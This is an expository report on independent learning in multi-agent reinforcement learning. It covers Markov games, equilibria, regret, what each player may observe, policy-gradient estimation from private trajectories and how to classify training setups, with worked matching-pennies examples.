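# Independent Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: What Each Player May Observe and Why It Matters

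## Markov games, equilibria and regret

In independent learning, several learners train in a shared environment, and each observes only the state, its own actions and its own rewards, not the other learners' actions, rewards or policies. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) describes each learner as improving its own behaviour while treating everything else, including the other learners, as a fixed part of the environment. Researchers have used the term "independent learner" since the 1990s.

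This situation is common. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) give two examples in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*: a market in which traders see the prices but not each other's orders, and robot soccer, in which a robot sees the whole field but has to infer an opponent's pass from the motion of the ball. Engineers also choose independent learning when the players could observe more. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) note in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that its computation grows only linearly with the number of learners and that single-learner software often works unchanged. Anyone who builds such a system needs to know what the restriction rules out. Anyone who reads that players "learned independently to play an equilibrium" needs to know this too, because "learned independently" and "equilibrium" each have several meanings.

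### The game and its notation

The standard model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Its learners are the players. With two of them, the game consists of:

- a set of states s;
- actions a for player one and b for player two;
- rewards r₁(s, a, b) and r₂(s, a, b);
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a, b), the probability that the next state is s′.

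At each step, both players observe the state s and act simultaneously. Each receives its reward, and the environment draws the next state from P, which depends only on the current state and actions. With more than two players, b denotes the actions of everyone except player one. In a zero-sum game, r₂ = −r₁, so it is enough to specify player one's reward, written r.

Every player in this report maximises its own reward, but some papers use other conventions. In the paper by Daskalakis and colleagues, player one minimises. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) uses costs instead of rewards, so its inequalities point the other way.

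An episode is one run of the game from a starting state to the end. In some papers it ends after a fixed number of steps H, and in others it can end at each step with some positive probability. A third convention is to discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, which amounts to ending the episode with probability 1 − γ at each step.

A policy π₁(a | s) gives the probability that player one takes action a in state s. Such a policy is called Markov because it depends only on the current state and, in games of fixed length, the step number. A history-dependent policy may also use what the player saw earlier in the episode. The value V₁(π₁, π₂) is player one's expected total reward over an episode when the players follow π₁ and π₂. Because this value depends on both policies, player one's best policy is defined only for a given policy of player two. The usual goal in a game is therefore an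 equilibrium rather than the optimal policy sought for a single learner.

The smallest useful example has one state and one step, which makes it a normal-form game. In matching pennies each player shows heads or tails. Player one earns 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and player two earns the opposite. If player one shows heads with probability p and player two with probability q, then

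V₁ = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

### Nash equilibrium and the duality gap

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, each randomised independently of the others, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In matching pennies the only one is p = q = 0.5. Against a 50/50 opponent the factor (2q − 1) is zero, so player one earns 0 on average whatever it does, and the same holds for player two. To test a candidate in a larger game, Albrecht and colleagues suggest taking each player in turn, fixing everyone else's policy, and solving the single-player problem that remains. The candidate is not an equilibrium if any player can do better this way.

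The duality gap turns this test into a number for two-player zero-sum games. It adds up what the two players could gain by deviating:

Gap(π₁, π₂) = max over π₁′ of V₁(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of V₁(π₁, π₂′).

In matching pennies, the gap is |2q − 1| + |2p − 1|, which is zero at the equilibrium, p = q = 0.5, and positive everywhere else. If p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, both players earn 0 on average, as they would in equilibrium, so their earnings alone don't reveal that player one could make 0.8 a round by switching to heads. The gap is therefore 0.8. If both players show heads 90% of the time, player one earns 0.64 a round and could gain another 0.16 by always showing heads, while player two could gain 1.44 by switching to tails, so the gap is 1.6.

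*The Harder Path* (2026) calls the same quantity the "exploitability gap". Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, use "total gap" for the version that sums over any number of players.

A gap of at most ε makes the pair an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. In a zero-sum game, each player's payoff is then within ε of its equilibrium payoff. This need not hold in other games. Albrecht and colleagues construct a two-player game whose only Nash equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 100. Another pair of actions gives each player only 1, but is a 1-Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain more than 1 by deviating alone. Readers can therefore learn little from a small ε in a general game about how well the players are doing.

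### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Nash equilibrium requires the players to randomise independently, but a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) does not. A CCE is a distribution over joint policies, and a single draw from it determines what every player plays. No player can gain by committing to a different policy before learning anything about the draw.

Suppose a public coin flip decides whether both players show heads or both show tails. Player one earns 1 every round and player two loses 1. If player two always showed heads instead, it would match player one only half the time and average 0. Committing to heads therefore gains it 1 per round on average, so the arrangement is not a CCE. Now suppose each pair of actions (heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails, tails–heads) is drawn with probability one quarter. Both players average 0, and either would still average 0 after committing to any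 fixed action, so this is a CCE.

In matching pennies, the Nash equilibrium is the only CCE. Whatever the opponent's frequencies, one of a player's two fixed actions earns at least 0, so each player must earn at least 0 in a CCE. Their earnings sum to zero, so both earn exactly 0, which is possible in a CCE only if all four outcomes are equally likely.

Nash equilibria and CCEs can differ in games that are not zero-sum. In the game of Chicken, two drivers on a collision course each stay or leave. Both get 0 if both stay and 6 if both leave; otherwise the one who stays gets 7 and the other gets 2. The Nash equilibrium in which both randomise pays each about 4.67. Albrecht and colleagues calculate that a draw giving probability one third each to "both leave", "only the first stays" and "only the second stays" pays each driver 5. A driver who instead commits in advance to staying or to leaving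 averages about 4.67 if the other follows the draw, so the draw is a CCE, but the drivers cannot produce it by randomising independently.

### Regret

Regret looks at a whole sequence of episodes from one player's side. It is the amount by which the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, would have out-earned what the player actually did. Over T episodes with policies π₁ᵗ and π₂ᵗ, player one's regret is

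Reg₁(T) = max over π₁ of Σₜ [V₁(π₁, π₂ᵗ) − V₁(π₁ᵗ, π₂ᵗ)].

Say player two shows heads 90% of the time for 60 rounds and 10% of the time for the next 40, while player one plays 50/50 throughout and expects to earn 0. Always showing heads would have earned 0.8 × 60 − 0.8 × 40 = 16, so the regret is 16, or 0.16 per round. Switching from heads to tails after round 60 would have earned 80. Ordinary regret does not count that missed gain, but a stricter measure called dynamic regret does. The comparison also keeps player two's policies fixed, so it ignores how player two might have reacted to a stream of heads.

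In Markov games with more than one step, the meaning of "no regret" depends on which policies the maximum ranges over. Suppose an episode consists of two rounds of matching pennies, and player two shows heads in both rounds of half the episodes and tails in both rounds of the rest. No fixed Markov policy averages more than 0 per episode. A history-dependent policy can show heads first, use its own reward to determine what player two is showing, and win the second round every time, for an average of 1. The same play by player one can therefore have no regret against Markov policies and a regret of 1 per episode against history-dependent ones. Foster and colleagues regard the guarantee against Markov policies as possibly too weak for general use.

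Every player's regret over T episodes is at most εT if and only if drawing one of the T joint policies uniformly at random gives an ε-approximate CCE. This follows from dividing the regret by T, provided that the definitions of regret and CCE allow the same deviations. All players must share the draw, so that each plays their policy from the same episode.

### The average of past policies and the last one

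Imagine that the two players show one side of the coin for certain, and that after each round the loser turns its coin over.

| Round | Player one | Player two | r | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | +1 | 2 |
| 2 | heads | tails | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | tails | tails | +1 | 2 |
| 4 | tails | heads | −1 | 2 |

After round 4 the cycle starts again. Each player has shown heads half the time, so the average policies are 50/50 and their duality gap is 0. Both players' regret is also 0. Yet in every round the loser could have gained 2 by switching, so that round's policies have a duality gap of 2, the largest the game allows.

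Saying that players "reach equilibrium" can therefore mean quite different things. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them: the gap of the average policies (here 0), the gap of the latest policies (2), the smallest gap so far (2) and the mean of all the gaps so far (2). Last-iterate convergence, the most demanding of the four, means that the gap of the latest policies goes to zero.

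Whether the average policy or the current policy matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to compute an equilibrium and deploy it afterwards can use the average, at least in a one-state game. The average does not protect players that earn or lose money while they learn, because their opponents face the current policy. Hait and colleagues point out that averages are also awkward to form when the policies are neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not in general average their behaviour. In a game with several steps, "average" is ambiguous. It can mean averaging the action probabilities state by state or drawing one whole past policy for each episode, and the two methods give different policies. In the two-round example, averaging state by state gives 50/50 in both rounds, which player one cannot exploit. If a whole past policy is drawn instead, player one can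 exploit it in the second round.

### What a player learns from one round

Theorems about learning in games also differ in how much feedback a player gets. Under exact-gradient feedback, player one receives the expected reward of each of its actions against the opponent's current policy. In matching pennies, against an opponent who plays heads 90% of the time, those rewards are exactly 0.8 for heads and −0.8 for tails. The feedback is called exact-gradient because these numbers are the gradient of V₁ with respect to player one's action probabilities. Under bandit feedback, player one sees only the reward it gets for the action it plays. If it shows heads, it gets +1 or −1 and learns nothing about tails.

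The difference is large in practice. A single reward for heads against this opponent has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the average of 100 such rewards is still typically off by 0.06. To learn about tails, the player has to play tails, which lowers its expected reward by 1.6 each time compared with heads. It is also unclear where exact gradients would come from. A player that knows the payoffs can calculate q = 0.9 from the expected reward of 0.8 for heads, so exact feedback effectively reveals the opponent's policy.

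For Markov games, Yorulmaz and colleagues define the same two levels of feedback. With full feedback, a player receives after each episode the exact expected future cost of each of its actions in every state. With partial feedback, it receives only its private trajectory of states, its own actions and its own costs (rewards in the notation used here). Bandit feedback with visible opponents lies between the two. Hait and colleagues give the examples of firms that see a competitor's prices and bidders that see the winning bid. These players see more than independent learning permits, since its formal protocol excludes the other players' actions.

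### The decision process that one player faces

Suppose that player two keeps its policy π₂ fixed. Player one can then forget that there is another player. It faces a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with one player, whose rewards and transitions are averages over what player two does:

r̃(s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) r₁(s, a, b)

P̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) observes that this process is as stable as any other single-player problem and that methods for a single learner are enough.

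Once player two learns, π₂ changes from episode to episode, and r̃ and P̃ change with it. In matching pennies, showing heads earns player one 0 on average against a 50/50 opponent and 0.8 against a 90/10 opponent, although the rules and player one's action are the same. In games with more states, the transition probabilities change too. If a door opens only when both players push, player one's push opens it half the time while player two pushes half the time, and 90% of the time once player two has learned to push that often. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It invalidates the usual guarantees for single learners, which assume that the expected consequences of an action in a given state stay the same over time.

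Player one helps to cause this kind of non-stationarity. Having found that heads earns 0.8, it shows heads more often. That makes tails profitable for player two, and once player two shows tails 90% of the time, heads earns player one −0.8. Player one's old data then biases its estimate. If half of its stored rewards for heads come from when player two played 50/50 and half from when player two showed heads 90% of the time, their average is about 0.4, which matches neither period and is far from the current −0.8. More data from those periods would not help, and player one never sees the policy whose change made the data obsolete.

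## Specifying what each player may observe

Whether a player can tell that its old data is out of date depends on what it may observe. Papers on independent learning often specify this with a phrase such as "local information", which fits several quite different set-ups. Daskalakis and colleagues wrote the rules as a protocol for two-player zero-sum games, and the same steps work for any number of players.

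### The protocol, step by step

1. Player one chooses a policy π₁ and player two chooses a policy π₂. Neither sees the other's choice.
2. The environment runs one episode. In each state s it draws player one's action from π₁(· | s) and player two's from π₂(· | s), pays the rewards and moves to the next state, until the episode ends.
3. Each player receives its private trajectory: the states, its own actions and its own rewards.
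4. Each player works out its next policy from what it has stored, and the next episode begins.

In computer science, an oracle answers one type of query and offers no other access. Daskalakis and colleagues call their version the independent oracle. Each player submits a policy, and the oracle returns one sampled episode, split into a private trajectory for each player. Daskalakis and colleagues also limit how much each player may store, so that the players cannot rebuild the whole game in memory and solve it.

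A small game shows how much the split removes. Two players play matching pennies for low stakes (1 per round) or high stakes (2 per round), starting low. After each round the episode ends with probability one quarter. Otherwise the next round has high stakes if player two has just shown heads, and low stakes if it has shown tails. One episode of three rounds might produce these records, with the state first, then the coins, then the rewards:

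| Round | Player one's record | Player two's record | Joint record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low, heads, +1 | low, heads, −1 | low, heads–heads, +1 and −1 |
| 2 | high, heads, −2 | high, tails, +2 | high, heads–tails, −2 and +2 |
| 3 | low, tails, −1 | low, heads, +1 | low, tails–heads, −1 and +1 |

A central trainer would have the joint record, and normally both policies as well. After enough episodes it could infer the rules from the data, because each of the eight combinations of two states and four coin pairs always gives the same reward. Player one sees only four combinations of state and own coin, and the reward for each varies from round to round for no reason that player can observe. The stakes also seem to change at random, although player two controls them completely.

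This assumes that player one does not know the rules. If it knew that it was playing matching pennies, it could infer from a reward of +1 after heads that player two had also shown heads, and so fill in the missing column. The next state can also reveal the other player's action, as in chess, where the board shows the opponent's last move. In such games, hiding the other player's actions withholds very little information.

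*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) defines a version of the protocol without episodes. Both players see the current state, act, observe a noisy reward whose average is the true payoff, and continue from the next state. A player can change its policy after every round, but nobody resets the game. The players may not communicate or share random bits. Cai and colleagues count an earlier algorithm as coupled because each player told its opponent a single number, the entropy of its policy, which measures how random the policy is.

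Cai and colleagues call the kind of learning they permit "uncoupled". In the older, weaker sense, a learning rule is uncoupled if it does not use the other players' payoff functions, though it may still react to their actions. Cai and colleagues require the rule to be radically uncoupled, which means that it uses neither the other players' payoffs nor their actions.

### Two meanings of "oracle"

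The independent oracle returns a sample, but elsewhere "oracle" often means a source of exact values or gradients. Daskalakis and colleagues also use the word this way when they discuss Anne Condon's 1990 work, in which each player can look up the exact value of its actions against the opponent's current policy. The full feedback that Yorulmaz and colleagues define is an oracle of this kind.

Computing such numbers requires knowing the transition function and every player's policy. A method that uses these numbers may update each player separately, but its feedback comes from a source with access to the whole game. The independent learning protocol allows only sampled private trajectories.

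Replacing exact values with samples takes some care. In the partial-feedback algorithm of Yorulmaz and colleagues, all players freeze their policies for a block of episodes. For each state and each of its own actions, a player averages the total cost that followed whenever it took that action there, and it updates its policy from these averages at the end of the block. This requires two conditions:

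- Every player must give each of its actions at least a small fixed probability.
- The game must then reach every state with at least some fixed probability per episode.

Without them, some averages would be based on little or no data. The players also have to change their policies at the same time, so they need to agree on the block length beforehand.

Confusing the two kinds of oracle leads to wrong conclusions about what independent players can do. In *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2022) write that computing gradients requires a simulator, an oracle or coordination, and they cite Daskalakis and colleagues among their examples. This is true of exact gradients, but a player can estimate its gradient from private trajectories alone. The players in the algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues do, however, have to agree in advance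 who takes the smaller steps.

### Estimating a gradient from a private record

Let x be the parameters of player one's policy π_x, and y those of player two's policy π_y. Write τ for a complete episode, including both players' actions, and R(τ) for player one's total reward in it. If ρ(s₀) is the probability of starting in s₀, the probability of the episode is

Pr(τ) = ρ(s₀) · Π_t π_x(a_t | s_t) · π_y(b_t | s_t) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, b_t),

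where the last transition is the one that ends the episode. Player one's value is the average reward over all possible episodes:

V₁(x, y) = Σ_τ R(τ) Pr(τ).

Player one wants to know how V₁ changes with x. The derivative of log f is f′/f, so the derivative of Pr(τ) equals Pr(τ) times the derivative of log Pr(τ):

∇ₓV₁ = Σ_τ R(τ) Pr(τ) ∇ₓ log Pr(τ).

Taking the logarithm turns the long product into a sum of separate terms. The terms for the starting state, for player two's policy and for the transitions do not contain x, so their derivatives are zero. Only player one's own policy remains:

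∇ₓV₁ = E[ R(τ) · Σ_t ∇ₓ log π_x(a_t | s_t) ].

Everything inside the brackets comes from player one's private trajectory or the policy it submitted, so player one can compute the bracket after each episode. The result is an unbiased estimate, meaning that its average over many episodes is the true gradient. This is the REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, and Daskalakis and colleagues prove that it is unbiased for both players. Player two's actions still influence the states and rewards, but the environment draws those actions from π_y, so averaging over episodes also averages over them.

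One round of matching pennies confirms this. If player one shows heads with probability p, its estimate is r/p after heads and −r/(1 − p) after tails. Suppose p = 0.5 and player two shows heads with probability q = 0.9. The estimate is then +2 when player two shows heads and −2 when player two shows tails, whichever side player one shows. Its average is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. Player one's expected reward is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and its derivative with respect to p is 2(2q − 1), which is also 1.6. The estimate is therefore correct on average, even though player one doesn't know q.

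The player can do the same with the three-round episode above, in which its total reward was −2. Suppose it shows heads with probability 0.5 in both states. At low stakes it showed heads once and tails once, so the two terms cancel. At high stakes it showed heads, so its estimate for that state is −2/0.5 = −4. With a step size of 0.01, it would lower its probability of heads at high stakes from 0.5 to 0.46.

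A single estimate can be far off. In the one-round example it is always +2 or −2, with a standard deviation of 1.2 around the true value of 1.6. If player one shows heads only 1% of the time, each rare heads gives an estimate of +100 or −100, and the standard deviation rises to about 9.9. Daskalakis and colleagues limit this by making each player mix in some uniformly random play:

π_x(a | s) = (1 − ε) x_{s,a} + ε/A,

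where A is the number of actions. No action's probability can then fall below ε/A. With rewards between −1 and 1, they prove that the variance is at most 24A²/(εζ⁴), where ζ is the smallest probability with which the game ends at any step. Long episodes therefore make the guarantee much weaker: halving ζ multiplies the bound by 16.

The estimate is also unbiased only for the policy that player two used in that episode. To reuse an old episode, player one can correct for changes in its own policy by reweighting the episode with the ratio of its new action probabilities to its old ones. Correcting for changes in player two's policy would require player two's actions and both versions of its policy, and player one has none of these. An unbiased gradient also does not guarantee that players who all follow their gradients will reach an equilibrium.

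### What a private record cannot reveal

The following two zero-sum games look the same to player one. In both, player two shows heads or tails at the start. Player one can stop and receive 0.4, which ends the episode, or go on. If it goes on, the next state is either red, where it receives 1, or blue, where it receives 0, and the episode then ends.

- In game A, player two's coin decides the next state: heads leads to blue and tails to red.
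- In game B, the environment flips a fair coin of its own, and player two's coin has no effect.

| Player two's policy | Chance of blue in A | Chance of blue in B | Value of going on in A | Value of going on in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| heads 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

As long as player two plays 50/50, player one's private records have the same distribution in both games, so player one cannot tell the games apart, however much data it collects. Yet the games have different equilibria. In game B, player one should go on, for an average payoff of 0.5. In game A, player two would always answer with heads, so player one should stop and take 0.4. A player that estimated the game from these records and then solved it could not know which solution was right.

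Player two could tell the games apart, because in game A the next state is always blue when player one goes on and player two plays heads. With a small change, neither player could tell. Suppose both players show coins and the next state is blue exactly when the coins match. If both play 50/50, each player sees blue half the time whether it shows heads or tails, just as it would if the environment flipped a coin. A central trainer, which sees both coins, would find the rule quickly, because ten fair coin flips would all fit it by chance only once in 1,024 attempts.

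Once player two moves to 90% heads, player one sees blue more often in game A and can infer that something other than a fixed coin is at work. It still cannot recover the transition function. Let q be the probability that player two shows heads, u the probability of blue after its heads, and v the probability of blue after its tails. Player one's records reveal only the sum

q·u + (1 − q)·v = 0.9.

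Game A with q = 0.9 fits this equation. So do a game in which tails leads to blue and player two shows heads 10% of the time, and a game in which player two has no influence and blue currently comes up 90% of the time. Each time player two changes policy, player one gets another equation but also another unknown q.

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that a player who cannot observe the opponents' actions cannot learn the transition function, even from infinitely many episodes. It concludes that methods which first explore the game and then commit to a solution cannot succeed without this information. REINFORCE avoids the problem because it never estimates the transition function. A player uses it to improve against what the others are doing now, so if player two starts to exploit its position in game A, player one's next gradients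 will reflect the change.

A player also cannot measure success from its own records alone. While player two holds its policy fixed, player one can use its own records to estimate how much it could gain by deviating, but this is only one of the two terms in the duality gap. The other requires player two's records.

### Reasons for the restriction, and an objection

In some systems, players cannot observe more. In others, engineers impose the restriction because they do not know which other players a player will encounter. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (Mao and Başar, 2021) assumes that a player does not know that others exist. In *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and Leslie, 2021), a player also need not know that the game is zero-sum. A learner written under these assumptions can run unchanged against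 one rival or alongside twenty partners, though guarantees proved for one case may not hold in the other.

Sharing information also raises problems of bandwidth, delay and privacy, according to Yorulmaz and colleagues. Maheshwari and colleagues, whose applications include traffic control and e-commerce, also cite communication limits and privacy. Competing sellers, for instance, have good reason not to send each other their sales figures after every price change.

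Centralised training also scales poorly with the number of players. If ten players have ten actions each, every state has ten billion joint actions, and a central trainer that estimates the consequences of each one needs data on all of them. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares how many episodes centralised and independent learning need to find an ε-approximate CCE in a game with S states and H steps. The best centralised method it cites needs on the order of H⁴S²·(A₁ × A₂ × … × A_m)/ε² episodes, where A_i is the number of actions of player i. V-learning, the paper's own method, needs about H⁵S·A/ε², where A is the largest single A_i. In the ten-player example, the product is ten billion and A is ten. V-learning avoids the product because each player estimates only how good each state is for itself, not how good each joint action is.

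A designer who controls all the players may not need to restrict what each one observes. Tian and colleagues distinguish this case, in which the designer wants good policies after as few episodes as possible, from the case in which one controls a single player and cannot control the others. In a simulator, the designer can easily record every action, and the extra information cannot hurt in principle, because any algorithm that runs on one player's private record can also run on the joint record and ignore the rest.

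The objection is right about what information is available, but it does not follow that the designer should use all of it. V-learning is attractive to such a designer because it ignores the joint actions, so the number of samples it needs does not grow with the product of the players' action counts. The algorithm of Tian and colleagues also ignores the opponents' actions, and its guarantee is better than those of earlier algorithms that used them, by a factor exponential in the number of opponents. If the players will keep learning after they leave the simulator, among players the designer does not control, their learning rule has to work on private records anyway.

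For a small game that stays in the simulator, the objection mostly holds. If two players have three actions each, there are only nine joint actions, and a designer who records them can tell game A from game B within a few episodes. The designer would gain little by forbidding this.

### Stating an observation model

The name of a setting is a poor guide to what the players observe, so it is safer to list each thing they can observe. Mao and Başar give four names for their setting: individual, decentralised, agnostic and independent learning. Tian and colleagues call a game "unknown" if the opponents' actions are hidden and "informed" if they are visible, but in both cases the player starts without knowing the transition function.

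A player may observe the state only partially or with noise, so a specification should describe what the player observes of it, not just whether it observes the state. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives each player a private, possibly noisy observation in place of the state. Players choose actions using a window of their own recent observations and actions, and share nothing. This protocol is stricter than that of Daskalakis and colleagues, whose players see the whole state. To obtain guarantees, the paper assumes, among other things, that each player's actions affect only its own part of the state, so that players affect each other only through rewards.

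*Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Ablin and Cohen, 2025) studies a learner that sees its opponent's actions but never its own reward. The games are zero-sum and symmetric, meaning that swapping the two players' policies reverses the payoff. The learner can keep its average payoff close to 0, the value of the game, by imitating its opponent state by state. This is not independent learning, where a player sees its own reward but not its opponent's actions. A summary that mentioned only "limited feedback" would not distinguish the two settings.

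The specification should list shared random bits because they often appear after training. In Mao and Başar's work, players learn from private records, but to play the resulting CCE they need a shared draw from their past policies, which a common random seed supplies. Jin and colleagues likewise define joint policies through a random sample that all players share.

The template below has eight items, filled in for three set-ups. If the players observe different things, each needs its own column. The last column describes only the learner, since its opponent may know the whole game.

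| Item | What to state | Daskalakis and colleagues | Mao and Başar | Ablin and Cohen (learner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | whole state or private observation | whole | whole | whole |
| Own action | seen or hidden | seen | seen | seen |
| Own reward | exact, noisy or hidden | seen | seen | hidden |
| Others' actions | seen, hidden or deducible | hidden | hidden | seen |
| Others' rewards | seen, hidden or deducible | deducible if the player knows the game is zero-sum | hidden | hidden |
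| Others' policies | seen or hidden, including summaries such as entropy | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Shared random bits | in training, in later play or never | never | in later play | never |
| Memory | number of past trajectories and policies | a constant number | past policies, for replay | no stated limit |

The specification should also state, beside the table, what the players know before training. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, separate three cases: players that know their own payoffs and the transition function and see the opponent's actions, players that know neither but still see the actions, and players with "minimal information", who do not see the actions either. Prior knowledge can change the table's entries. For example, if a player knows the rules of matching pennies, the entry for others' actions can change from "hidden"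 to "deducible".

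## Checking whether a training setup is independent

A specification describes what the players are meant to observe, but the training program may give them more. A simulator usually holds everyone's data in one process, so one line of code can feed player two's observations into player one's network. The extra data may be available only while the players learn, so training and execution need separate descriptions. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) therefore distinguishes the player, which chooses actions, from the algorithm, which updates the player's policy.

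### Levels of access

Amato divides training methods into three groups:

- In centralised training and execution, one controller receives every player's observations and chooses every player's action. One of Amato's examples is AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II in which a single learner commands all the units on its side.
- In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), the algorithm may use all players' observations and actions, the underlying state and the players' policies. Each finished policy then acts on its own player's observations.
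- In decentralised training and execution, the algorithm and the player both work with one player's information.

Amato knows of no formal definition of CTDE and uses the term broadly, for any method whose learning relies on information or coordination that is missing during execution.

Several well-known methods differ mainly in what their critics receive. In an actor-critic method, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second network that estimates future rewards. The actor learns from the critic's estimates but plays without them. MADDPG and MAPPO are CTDE methods of this type. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, describe critics that receive the joint observation during training and actors that receive only their own player's observation. Independent PPO, or IPPO, gives each player an actor and a critic that both use that player's observations alone. (PPO, proximal policy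 optimisation, is a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy. MAPPO is its CTDE version.)

In self-play, a learner trains against copies of itself. Daskalakis and colleagues class this as centralised because one controller optimises all the players' policies together. But "self-play" can also mean only that the players run the same algorithm, with each learning from its own records. Bai, Jin and Yu use the term this way in the title of their 2020 paper on Nash V-learning, a method that Daskalakis and colleagues count as independent.

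Game theorists draw finer distinctions among learners without a controller. Uncoupled rules, which do not use the other players' payoff functions, go back to Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) restates a version in which a player may use its own full payoff function and everyone's strategies. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) adds that, after each round, a player may learn the exact probabilities in the other's strategy or just one action drawn from them.

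In a zero-sum game, a ban on using the opponent's payoff function has no effect, because a player that knows its own payoffs can find its opponent's by reversing the signs. The word "uncoupled" in a paper on zero-sum games is therefore informative only if the paper defines it more strictly than this ban.

Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret Testing*, study the stricter, radically uncoupled rules, which do not use the opponent's actions either. *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (2014) uses "completely uncoupled", a term it credits to Yakov Babichenko, for players that see only their own past actions and payoffs. "Strongly uncoupled" allows richer feedback, though it sounds just as strict. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim, in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Algorithms for Zero-Sum Games*, apply it to players that know neither the payoff table nor the opponent's number of actions but do receive exact-gradient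 feedback, which no private trajectory contains.

| Level | Available in training | Available in execution | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | all players' observations, actions and rewards | all players' observations | AlphaStar, for the units on its side |
| CTDE | any joint information, including other players' observations, policies or weights | own observations | MADDPG; MAPPO; self-play with one network; independent PPO with shared weights |
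| Learners that see others' actions | state, everyone's actions, own rewards and sometimes others' rewards | state, plus others' past actions if the policy uses them | joint-action learners |
| Uncoupled | own payoff function, everyone's past strategies or actions | the same, since learning continues during play | Hart and Mas-Colell's rules |
| Strongly uncoupled | the expected reward of each own action, kept in limited storage | the same | the algorithm of Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim |
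| Radically uncoupled | own actions and rewards, plus the states in a Markov game | the states | independent PPO with separate networks |

A joint-action learner estimates a value for each combination of the players' actions, while an independent learner estimates values only for its own actions. With two players and three actions each, a joint-action learner estimates nine values per state and an independent learner estimates three. A joint-action learner that uses only its own rewards is also uncoupled, so the levels overlap.

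### The timetable loophole

Players that follow an agreed plan can work out what they do not observe, so restricting what each player observes does not make the players independent.

One example is a zero-sum game with one state and three actions per player. The rewards are fixed, and neither player knows them. Both players run a program that contains the following timetable of actions for the first nine rounds. The last row shows what player one earns.

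| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player one plays | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Player two plays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Player one's reward | 0 | −1 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | +1 | 0 |

Player one's private trajectory for round 3 contains only its action, 1, and its reward, +2. According to the timetable, player two played action 3 in that round, so player one can enter +2 in its payoff table for the pair (1, 3). By the end of round 9, player one has completed its table, and player two has built the same table with the signs reversed.

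Each player then solves the game alone, using linear programming, and both find the same equilibrium, in which each plays the three actions with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Against this policy, every action earns player one an average of 0. Action 1, for instance, earns −1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 0. The duality gap is zero from round 10 onwards.

Neither player saw the other's actions, rewards or policy, and they exchanged no messages. Yet each rebuilt the joint record and solved the game as a central planner would. Noisy rewards only slow this down. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, playing each pair 100 times, or 900 rounds in total, estimates every entry to within about 0.1.

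A timetable also lets a player learn transition rules. In the game with red and blue states, player one could estimate only the sum q·u + (1 − q)·v, because it did not know how often player two showed heads. Suppose the timetable makes player two show heads in one block of episodes and tails in the next. Then q is 1 in the first block and 0 in the second, so player one can measure u and v separately.

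Hiding the number of actions does not close the loophole either. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim point out that the players could alternate between recovering pieces of the payoff table and solving the square blocks they have recovered so far, until they detect an equilibrium.

### Limited private storage

Daskalakis and colleagues exclude such schemes by limiting each player's private storage to a constant number of past trajectories and parameter vectors. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim had earlier set a similar limit for one-state games, allowing a constant number of payoff vectors and strategies, or running totals of them, plus a few counters such as the round number.

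"Constant" means the allowance does not grow with the game. If both players have 1,000 actions, the payoff table has a million entries, and a player that can keep ten one-round trajectories cannot store it. Ordinary learning rules need much less storage. For example, a policy-gradient player can keep one parameter vector and discard each episode after using it.

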